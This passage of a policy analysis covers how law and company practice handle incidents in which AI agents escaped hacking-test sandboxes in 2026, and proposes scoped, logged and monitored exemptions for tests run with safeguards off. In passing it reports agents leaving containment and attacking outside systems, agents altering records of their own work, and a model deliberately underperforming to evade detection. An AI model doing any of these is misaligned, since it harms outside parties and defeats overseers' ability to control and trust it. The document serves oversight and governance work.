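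Article 2(6) fits a deliberately flawed model built for an academic study. A helpful-only version of a commercial model is a harder case because, although the company makes it for research, that research supports a product launch. Most of the argument is therefore about Article 2(8).

On the simplest reading, Article 2(8) exempts a developer's own tests, since running a hacking benchmark on an unreleased model is almost by definition testing before release. The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously apply to an escape, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The testers at OpenAI and Irregular had meant to keep their test inside such an environment. A company would then have no duties under the AI Act when such a test went wrong, though Article 2(8) still requires it to follow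 other EU law.

Under the opposing reading, an agent that is attacking a real company is operating in real-world conditions, even if the testers didn't plan for that to happen. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

A related argument is that the exclusion doesn't remove the special duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires companies to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, and the reference to development would mean little if the duty began only at release. A recital, part of the Act's non-binding introduction, adds that these models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But the same recital excludes models used solely for research before release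 from the definition of a general-purpose model, so it can be cited for either view.

A third route for the Commission would be to treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market. It told MLex that internal use, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count, and that it would assess each incident separately. If internal use does count, the exclusion could end well before the public launch. This argument seems more plausible for a model that staff already use to build the company's products than for OpenAI's research model, which only a few people used.

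The exclusion also can't cover models that are already on the market. Customers regained access to Mythos 5 on 1 July, after a suspension caused by US export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The UK institute tested Mythos 5 later that month. If Anthropic was also offering the model in the EU at the time, the company would struggle to describe those tests as testing before release.

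The wording of Article 2(8) favours the developers if a test stays contained, but is much less clear about an escape. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to settle the question soon. He told MLex that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty", and that the Act would need updating if the exclusion turned out to be too broad.

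### The Commission's investigations

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's attacks.

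Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, considered them insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office's requests concern security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether companies run models in environments the models can't escape. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, publicly described the requests without naming the companies.

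The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping human control. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts, including Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The panel can alert the AI Office to risks, but its role is only advisory.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only information requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU. An incident that came to light around the start of September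 had involved a German website.

People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Under this theory, the question is how the company prepared, such as whether it had considered that agents might misuse a package service, rather than the escape itself. But the theory holds only if the duty to assess risks applies to internal research, which some lawyers dispute. A fine can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, so either company would have good reason to contest one.

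*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including blocking a model's release, if it finds initial evidence that a company has broken the Act. This seems to contradict Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex, who thinks that fines are the AI Office's strongest tool and that it can't keep a model off the European market. Blocking a release would not stop the company from testing the model internally. The Commission might try to halt the tests themselves, since the regulation doesn't limit interim measures to blocking a release, but it would again have to show that the Act applied to the tests.

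### Access to versions with fewer safeguards

The EU also has a voluntary code that explains how companies can meet their duties under the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list of signatories.

Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to give their evaluation teams adequate access, including, where appropriate, to "the model version(s) with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". It gives the example of a helpful-only version, "if it exists", so a company doesn't have to create one. Companies must also take into account the security risks of giving deeper access.

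These terms apply to independent outside evaluators as well as the company's own staff. The evaluators should get enough engineering support to find refusals that may have lowered a model's score. They should also get enough time, but the code gives the 20 business days mentioned earlier as an example, not a fixed minimum.

The code also prevents a company from basing its risk assessment only on the product with safeguards. Its definition of a model includes the model's most advanced versions, even those with "limited or no" safeguards, if they contribute to the risk.

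A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also skip the evaluation if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

Companies that sign the code agree not to log or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which puts the privacy of tests ahead of catching misuse where the two conflict. Separately, they agree to isolate models in sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out, so they still need strong isolation when they give evaluators deep access.

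For its own evaluations, the Commission can demand more access than the code gives outside testers. Its procedural rules let it request a model's weights, source code and every level of access the company's employees have. The company must remove technical constraints that would seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging. The rules don't mention helpful-only models, but a classifier that blocked most test questions would seem to be a constraint the company must remove, and the Commission could reasonably ask for a helpful-only version that employees already used. If the model is still in research, the company might reply that the model isn't yet a general-purpose model under the Act.

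The Commission can appoint outside experts for this work, and must consider any contracts they have had with the company over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo and METR, for example, would have to account for their agreements with OpenAI. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible because so few organisations can do these tests.

### When a company has to report an accident to the EU

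The voluntary code has no exemption for accidents during tests. Companies agree to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. They have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

Each deadline runs from the day the company learns its model was involved. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its tests on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July. Anthropic found its three incidents on 24 July, so its deadline would have been 29 July. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and which model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

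The weakness of this arrangement is that the reporting period starts only when the company learns of an incident. For Anthropic's earliest incident, that would have been about three months later, when the company reviewed its records. A company that never checked would have nothing to report, so prompt reporting depends on the monitoring discussed earlier.

A company could also dispute whether a breach was a serious incident. The AI Act's definition lists death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, but doesn't mention cyberattacks. The code does mention them, but it gives priority to the Act's definitions. If an agent guesses a password and reads a few private files, that might count as a serious incident under the code but not under the Act.

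### State laws in the United States

American laws on AI often apply when a company "deploys" a model. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and proposals in early 2025 and found that most of their definitions could cover more than public release. Some explicitly included internal use.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has separate rules for a developer's internal use of its own models. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's emergency office, normally every three months. These duties don't depend on a public release, so they can apply to an unreleased model that staff use.

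The law's rules on reporting incidents are much narrower. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but most incidents on the law's list involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing the companies disclosed in 2026 came close to those thresholds.

SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It exempts only evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. ExploitGym measures hacking, not whether a model will deceive OpenAI, so the exemption wouldn't obviously cover the agents that altered records of their own work. But California would have to show that these small trials revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is far from certain.

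New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, too late to cover the 2026 incidents. Both resemble California's law, so they will probably raise similar questions about tests. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules on internal use even when there is no incident to report.

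### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models and to report certain incidents to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary could order a company to restrict a model or shut it down. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

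Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). They cited the Hugging Face attack, but Tom's Hardware noted that an identical attack apparently wouldn't trigger the emergency powers, because the bill excludes events during tests.

An incident is reportable if a model sabotages a shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, escapes human control, or unintentionally causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. These count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

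Some exclusion of this kind makes sense because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, as OpenAI did when it told Astra to underperform without getting caught. Reporting every such result would make the serious ones hard to find. But the exclusion depends on whether the event happened during a test, with no exception for harm to outsiders.

If a model escapes during a test, a company could call the test "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The test arguably no longer counts as red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment". The table shows how the exclusion would probably have applied to the incidents of 2026 if the bill had been law.

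| Incident | What the model was doing | Would the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet at OpenAI, May | Training | Probably not |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Hacking benchmark | Yes, on the plain wording |
| Anthropic and Irregular, from April | Capture-the-flag exercises | Yes, on the plain wording |
| UK institute, July | Attacks on simulated networks | Yes, on the plain wording |
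| OpenAI and Irregular, disclosed in August | Hacking test | Yes, on the plain wording |
| Meta, disclosed in August | Run by an outside testing company | Probably |
| OpenAI, September | Training on a search task | Probably not |

Oddly, OpenAI could have left the attack on Hugging Face unreported, but might have had to report the September escape, which had no known outside victim, because it happened in training.

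Even the September escape might not qualify. The bill covers companies that make an AI system available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A model that only the company's staff use meets neither condition, so OpenAI could argue that the bill doesn't apply to such a model, whether it is being trained or tested.

The Secretary could correct that problem in the annual updates the bill requires to its definitions of covered companies and technology. The bill doesn't give the Secretary similar power over the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to change the exclusion for tests. The text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own models, so its drafters probably didn't have an escape like this in mind. In August, Lieu cited the continuing hacks as a reason to pass the bill that year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu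 (2026).

### The rules compared

The clearest duty to report an accident during a test comes from the EU's code, which companies can choose not to sign.

| Rule | Status | Does the duty start before release? | Is testing exempt? | Must a company report a test incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Disputed | Yes before release, except in real-world conditions | Disputed for unreleased models |
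| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes | No | Yes, if serious, within 2 to 15 days |
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes, for risks from internal use | Only for deception that the test was designed to elicit | Only if it meets a narrow definition, within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Probably, as in California | Probably as in California | Only if it meets the law's definition, within 72 hours |
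| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Probably, as in California | Probably as in California | Only if it meets the law's definition |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Unclear for models used only internally | Yes | No |

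## How could an exemption be scoped, logged and limited?

An end-of-training rule would need exemptions, because some tests only work with a safeguard off. Published proposals contain most parts of a workable exemption, but none has them all. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a review of its third-party testing. The review covers how to identify higher-risk tests, agree on their scope, and judge requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also covers isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, covers tests of hacking ability, including those with safeguards reduced or disabled. It is mainly for senior leaders who authorise such tests.

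### Scope

An exemption request is better if it names a decision that the result could change, such as whether the model needs stronger protections before release. A purpose such as "safety research" would cover almost anything. Naming a decision stops a company from keeping an unprotected model in case it turns out to be useful. It also makes exploratory work harder, because researchers looking for unknown problems can't say in advance what they will decide. Those researchers could instead have a small standing allowance, such as three days on a closed network.

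The request should also identify the model version. Approving a single snapshot is the tightest option, but a company that tests many would have to file many requests. Approving a whole training run reduces paperwork but risks extending permission for a weak early snapshot to a much stronger later one. An approver could allow the whole run but require a new request once a snapshot beats the original snapshot by a set margin on an agreed test.

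An exemption request should list each safeguard as blocking, recording only, or off, because "reduced safeguards" is too vague. OpenAI's phrase "reduced cyber refusals" left outsiders unsure what it had changed. Listing each safeguard prevents a team from removing five when the test requires removing only one. The difficulty is mostly in engineering, since a company may have built its safeguards so that they can only be switched off together.

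Permission can go to a team or to named people. Names are easier to check against a login record, but someone has to update the list when a tester falls ill. Charnock and colleagues also recommend separation of duties, a practice from other industries that divides a sensitive job between people. Here, the person running the test wouldn't be able to edit its logs. They warn that such controls take staff time and some companies have few people with the right experience.

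An exemption with no end date can become routine. A fixed end date prevents this but may cut off a test just as an unexpected result appears, so the approver might allow one short extension in that case. Two weeks would be generous by current standards, since Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives 48 to 72 hours as the typical turnaround for its tests, which usually involve thousands of runs.

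### Records

| Record | Options | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Counts only, flagged sessions, or everything | A tester gets dangerous help unrelated to the test | A store of dangerous text that someone could steal |
| Tool actions and network traffic | Summaries or every action | An agent leaves the test environment unnoticed | Very large files |
| The model's written reasoning | Discard or keep | Investigators can't tell a mistake from a deliberate breach | Outsiders may see trade secrets |
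| Approvals and changes | Email, or a log that nobody can edit | A team quietly widens its own exemption | A short delay for each change |

The company also has to decide how long to keep these records, and a year seems a reasonable minimum. The 2026 incidents suggest that the 30 days in the Future of Life Institute's survey would be too short for tests with agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found its fourth incident, which dated from January. Its first search had missed some of the records, and staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR. If Anthropic had deleted its records after 30 days, it would have lost the evidence about six months before anybody looked for it.

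Someone also has to search the records, and random sampling will probably miss rare events. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. If one run in a test of 2,000 goes wrong, a reviewer who reads 100 runs chosen at random has a 5 percent chance of reading the one that went wrong.

An automated search can cover every transcript, but ordinary classifiers don't help much because they also flag the hacking that the test is meant to include. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million (just under 2 percent) that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

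### Limits

A tester can check containment by reading the configuration, by testing for a connection from inside, or by having the model look for a way out under supervision. Each method takes longer than the one before and finds more problems. According to Irregular, an environment can become unsafe even if nobody changes it, because somebody may register a real website under the name of a fictional target. Irregular plans to recheck its environments before every run. A full day of checks would take up half of a 48-hour test.

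Stop conditions work best if the approver writes them before anyone has a reason to keep going. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after an alert. A condition such as "stop if an agent takes control of any system outside its task" would have left them with less to decide. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) suggests another trigger, an AI agent misusing computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run. Under the Australian guidance, organisations should rehearse the emergency shutdown and use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. Automatic stops mean losing some data, because some alarms will be false.

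Access should lapse at the end of the exemption unless someone renews it. If the company only switched off classifiers, it then has to delete just the accounts and the configuration, since there is no special model. If it provided a helpful-only model, it has to delete the model or keep it in locked storage.

The exemption must also specify who is told about an accident. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company declined to say whether the same flaw had affected other clients. Irregular later wrote that all the public disclosures by its customers traced back to the same issue. An exemption could require an evaluator to warn every client that used the faulty environment. This would reduce confidentiality somewhat, and would produce too many trivial reports if the threshold were too low. Logging near misses privately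 and giving prompt notice of anything that reaches an outsider would keep the number of reports manageable.

### An illustration: two weeks with the classifiers off

The company, model and numbers in this example are invented. A team has finished training Model M and wants to measure its hacking ability.

| Item | Request |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether Model M solves at least 50 percent of attempts at 100 hacking tasks, the level at which the company must strengthen its protections before release |
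| Model version | One snapshot from the end of training, with no retraining |
| Safeguard removed | Cybersecurity classifiers record but don't block |
| Safeguards kept | Refusal training, live monitoring, network isolation, security of the weights |
| People | Six named testers |
| Duration | 14 days, with access to the model on days 3 to 10 |
| Amount | 2,000 runs, 20 for each task |
| Internet access | None; the team supplies saved documentation |

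The approver asks what the company will do differently if the score is 40 percent instead of 60. The team can answer because the threshold triggers a specific set of protections. The approver then asks whether an existing, looser configuration would be enough. The team tried 20 runs with it, and the classifiers ended 19 of them early.

The team expects the model to refuse few tasks. It agrees that if the model refuses more than 5 percent, it will file a new request for a helpful-only version instead of broadening this one. The approver also asks who can stop the test overnight, and whether that person's bonus depends on the launch. The team had named its own manager, whom the approver replaces with two reviewers from the security department who will take turns on duty.

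The approver grants the request on these conditions:

1. By the end of day 2, a reviewer confirms from inside the environment that it has no connection to the internet, and the model makes a supervised attempt to get out.
2. The team shows that every task has a solution.
3. An automatic check repeats the connection test each morning and looks for real websites that share a name with a fictional target.
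4. The prompt lists the permitted targets and forbids all others.
5. A run ends if the model acts against anything off the list. The whole test pauses if anything tries to connect to an outside address, if the monitor fails, or if an unlisted person logs in.
6. Only the duty reviewer can restart a paused test, and must write down why.
7. Tasks, transcripts and methods stay out of training data.
8. The testers' accounts expire at the end of day 10, and the company keeps the records for a year.
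9. If the model affects an outside system, the company tells its owner within 24 hours of finding out.

The team fills in a short record every day. This is the one for day 6:

| Entry | Day 6 |
|---|---|
| Morning containment check | Passed |
| Runs started | 250 |
| Runs finished | 245 |
| Runs that crashed | 3 |
| Runs ended by the monitor | 2 |
| Runs the classifiers would have blocked | 248 |
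| People who logged in | 4 of the 6 testers |
| Changes to prompts, tools or network | None |
| Pauses | 2 hours 40 minutes, after a failed attempt to reach an outside address |
| Reason for restart | A software tool had looked for a routine update; the team switched that feature off |

The last entry also shows a mistake in the table. The row for changes lists "None", but the team changed a tool's settings. The reviewer corrects the row the next morning. Small errors like this are a good reason for someone outside the team to read the record while the test is still running.

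In the closing review, reviewers find that the model solved the task in 1,160 of the 2,000 runs, or 58 percent. Another 40 runs never finished, but even if the model had solved them all, the score would have been only 60 percent, so the interruptions can't change the decision. The reviewers read every run that the monitor ended and check a sample of the successes for cheating. They also confirm that the accounts are closed and the classifiers are blocking again. The classifiers would have stopped 1,984 of the runs, so the test did need the exemption.

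The model was available for eight of the 14 days, so checks and review took up the other six. A company could shorten that time by reusing an environment it has already checked, but it would still have to repeat the connection test.

### Which conditions would have mattered in 2026?

The table applies these conditions to the incidents that companies and the UK institute disclosed in July and early August 2026.

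| Condition | Hugging Face | Irregular's tests | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection test before each run | Little help, since agents used unknown flaws | Would have found the open connection | No help, since access was deliberate |
| Approver must agree to internet access | No direct access to approve | Would have exposed the misunderstanding | Would have forced someone to weigh the risk |
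| Every task has a solution | Would have removed a motive to cheat | Unclear | Might have caught the faulty prompt |
| Live monitoring with automatic stops | Would have ended the June run about a week earlier | Could have replaced months of delay with minutes or hours | Could have ended runs days earlier |
| Outside approval before a restart | Might have prevented the July attack | No effect, since nobody had noticed | No effect |
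| Named users, expiry and deletion | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |

The restart condition might have mattered most to Hugging Face. Before OpenAI resumed its tests, a reviewer from outside the team could have asked what the agents had been doing on the package service. But the responders didn't yet know how much the agents had communicated, so the reviewer might have approved the restart anyway.

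The last row of the table lists protections against people who misuse or steal a model. Neither misuse nor theft was the problem in these cases, but these protections matter more for a helpful-only model that answers questions about weapons.

### Safety research or capability research?

An exemption for safety work needs to distinguish it from capability research, which aims to make models more able. Many projects serve both purposes. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the example of using AI to write code that filters training data. The same kind of code can remove documents about weapons or select text that will make the next model smarter.

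| Activity | Safety use | Capability use | A limit that someone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Shows what an attacker could achieve | Better prompts and tools improve the product | Release the score and hold back the method |
| Writing hard hacking tasks | Measures danger | Supplies training material | Keep tasks and transcripts out of training |
| Filtering data | Removes dangerous documents | Selects more useful text | Approve a list of what the filter removes |
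| Studying why a model cheats | Makes misconduct less likely | Makes the model more reliable at work | None that separates the two cleanly |

Anthropic is trying out a version of this boundary. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company is taking voluntary steps towards the legislation he proposes, including a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

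This wording prohibits one use and doesn't list any permitted ones, so safety tests, security work and ordinary office tasks all seem to be allowed during the 14 days. An exemption for unmitigated models should instead permit only the uses it lists, because a use nobody thought of could be dangerous.

The commitment also depends on what the research is *aimed* at. A team could honestly aim to measure hacking ability and still discover a technique that improves the next model. Amodei's proposal for legislation, also quoted by Häggström, would bar a company for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a significantly more capable model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". This wording seems to cover the effect as well as the intention, so it would be harder to evade, but it might also prohibit safety work that happens to improve capabilities.

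A third approach would be to control what leaves the test. Scores and warnings could go to the people deciding on safeguards, but the teams building the next model would not receive transcripts, tasks or retrained weights. An auditor can check where a file went far more easily than what a researcher intended. These restrictions would not stop testers from remembering useful tricks, and a company that kept testers away from training work for long would struggle to recruit them.

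Critics mostly object that 14 days is too short. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that Amodei himself recommends a much longer wait, though he says Anthropic may extend the 14 days. Häggström wants the company to stop altogether. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but also favours a pause, followed by an attempt at an international deal.

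Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effect of making researchers wait before using a new AI model. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect was small because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

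This suggests that a waiting period would not slow AI down much, but also that a narrower rule, a ban on using exempted copies for capability research, should be a very small burden on a company. Researchers who want to improve the next model can use the ordinary version of the current one, and would rarely need a copy with its safeguards off. A waiting period could even help the testers, who would have the new model to themselves for two weeks.

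### Full logs or private tests?

*Zero data retention* means a company doesn't store a customer's requests or the model's answers once it has processed them. OpenAI has sometimes given evaluators zero data retention, which protects their test questions. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice need evaluators' permission to log their work. An exemption that required the company to log everything would break these arrangements unless the evaluator agreed to the logging beforehand.

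The company can resolve part of the conflict by separating monitoring from storage. An automated monitor can read each action, stop a dangerous run and discard the text, keeping only the alert. The evaluator still has to allow the monitoring, but no employee gets a copy of the test questions.

Zero retention makes it harder to investigate incidents later. Anthropic found its incidents months afterwards because it had the transcripts. If it had stored nothing, it would have depended on Irregular to keep the transcripts, search them and report any incidents, even though reporting them would have hurt Irregular's business.

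| Who holds the records | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Can investigate immediately | Sees the evaluator's test questions |
| The evaluator | Keeps the test private | Could lose, edit or withhold evidence of its own mistakes |
| The company, with the records sealed | Survives a dispute or the evaluator's closure | Nobody notices a problem unless something triggers the opening |
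| An independent custodian | Neither side can alter the records alone | Costs money and creates another target for thieves |

Sealed records are encrypted so that the company can open them only with a key from the evaluator or a third party. The contract would have to list the triggers for opening them, such as a monitor's alert, a complaint from an outsider or a request from a regulator. Irregular recommends agreeing before a test starts on terms for sharing transcripts, which would avoid negotiating during an emergency. If the evaluator held the only key, it could still refuse to provide it, so a third party should have a copy of the key.

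An evaluator that keeps its own records could give the company a digital fingerprint of each day's records, which would reveal any later edit. The evaluator could still omit a run before making the fingerprint, but the company can check for gaps by comparing the records with its own counts of requests and tokens, which don't reveal the evaluator's questions.

Hurel and colleagues list data minimisation among their security principles, meaning that an organisation should collect and keep no more than it needs. For hacking tests with agents, it needs nearly all the records, because the evidence of an escape may be in a single action. In a biology test without tools, the model can't break into other computers, but the transcripts may contain instructions for a weapon, so it would be safer to keep the scores and alerts in ordinary storage, seal the dangerous answers and set a date for deleting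 them.

For most outside tests, it looks best to split the logs between the company and an independent custodian. The company keeps records of network traffic, logins, token counts and alerts, while the custodian keeps the encrypted prompts and answers. Small evaluators that cannot afford a custodian could use sealed records on the company's servers, with another evaluator holding the spare key.

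### Who approves, and who audits?

| Body | Advantage | Weakness | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The research team | Knows the test and can act immediately | Judges its own request | Repeats of a test under terms already approved |
| A separate internal body | Can see company secrets and answer within a day | Answers to executives who want the launch | Approving most requests |
| An outside evaluator | Doesn't depend on the launch | The company may choose or pay it | Auditing requests and records |
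| A government | Can punish a company that breaks the rules | May be slow or short of experts | The most dangerous tests, and incident reports |

Government approval would be too slow for most tests. An official who needed five working days to decide would take longer than one of Irregular's tests. An internal body can decide faster, but it is an effective check only if its members can refuse without harming their careers. Letting them report disagreements to the board or an outside auditor could help protect them.

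The auditor needs to see refused requests as well as granted ones, and to compare the terms the approver agreed to with what happened. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who would be well placed to do this if they could publish the results. An evaluator shouldn't audit an exemption for its own test.

Government involvement doesn't make a test safe either, as the UK institute's own incident showed. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests afterwards. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several of its teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, then tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of the tests. The institute resumed most of its testing about two months after the incident.

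Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. An agency could use the same licences to decide who may audit exemptions, instead of leaving that choice to the companies. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* recommends that companies quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. A government could receive such warnings without approving each test in advance.

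### Too broad or too narrow?

If an exemption is too broad, the rule could apply to very little. For example, if "evaluation" covers any use from which a company might learn something, any employee could qualify. Renewals can have the same effect if a two-week permission is renewed all year. The best warning sign would be the share of a model's internal use that takes place under exemptions. A share of 30 percent, for instance, would mean that much of the work was done without all the required safeguards, even if each request looked careful. Companies could publish this share along with the number of requests they granted, refused and renewed.

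Narrow exemptions could do as much damage, though less obviously. A company that could test GPT-6 Astra only with its standard safeguards on might have believed that the model could barely write exploits. Slow approval is also a problem. Wijk and colleagues needed GPT-5.6 Sol without its classifiers during their six days at OpenAI, and a committee that met every two weeks might have given its answer after they had left.

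Careless testing also causes delays, such as the UK institute's two-month pause. The evidence from 2026 therefore favours giving testers fairly wide freedom to remove safeguards, with strict rules on containment, monitoring and restarts. A company could give standing approval to tests on a closed network, with live monitoring, no retraining and a two-week limit. Tests involving internet access, retraining or a helpful-only model that can provide information about weapons would need individual review. Standing approval would let routine tests start the same day, though someone would have to check regularly that the tests still met the terms.

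Another option is to write a rule that needs fewer exemptions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sorts protections by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at public release. Under a rule like this, a team could switch off a misuse classifier inside a research sandbox without asking for an exemption. The rule would work well for hacking agents if the sandbox held, but it would do little about an employee who asks a helpful-only model how to make a pathogen, because a sandbox can't contain information the employee has read.
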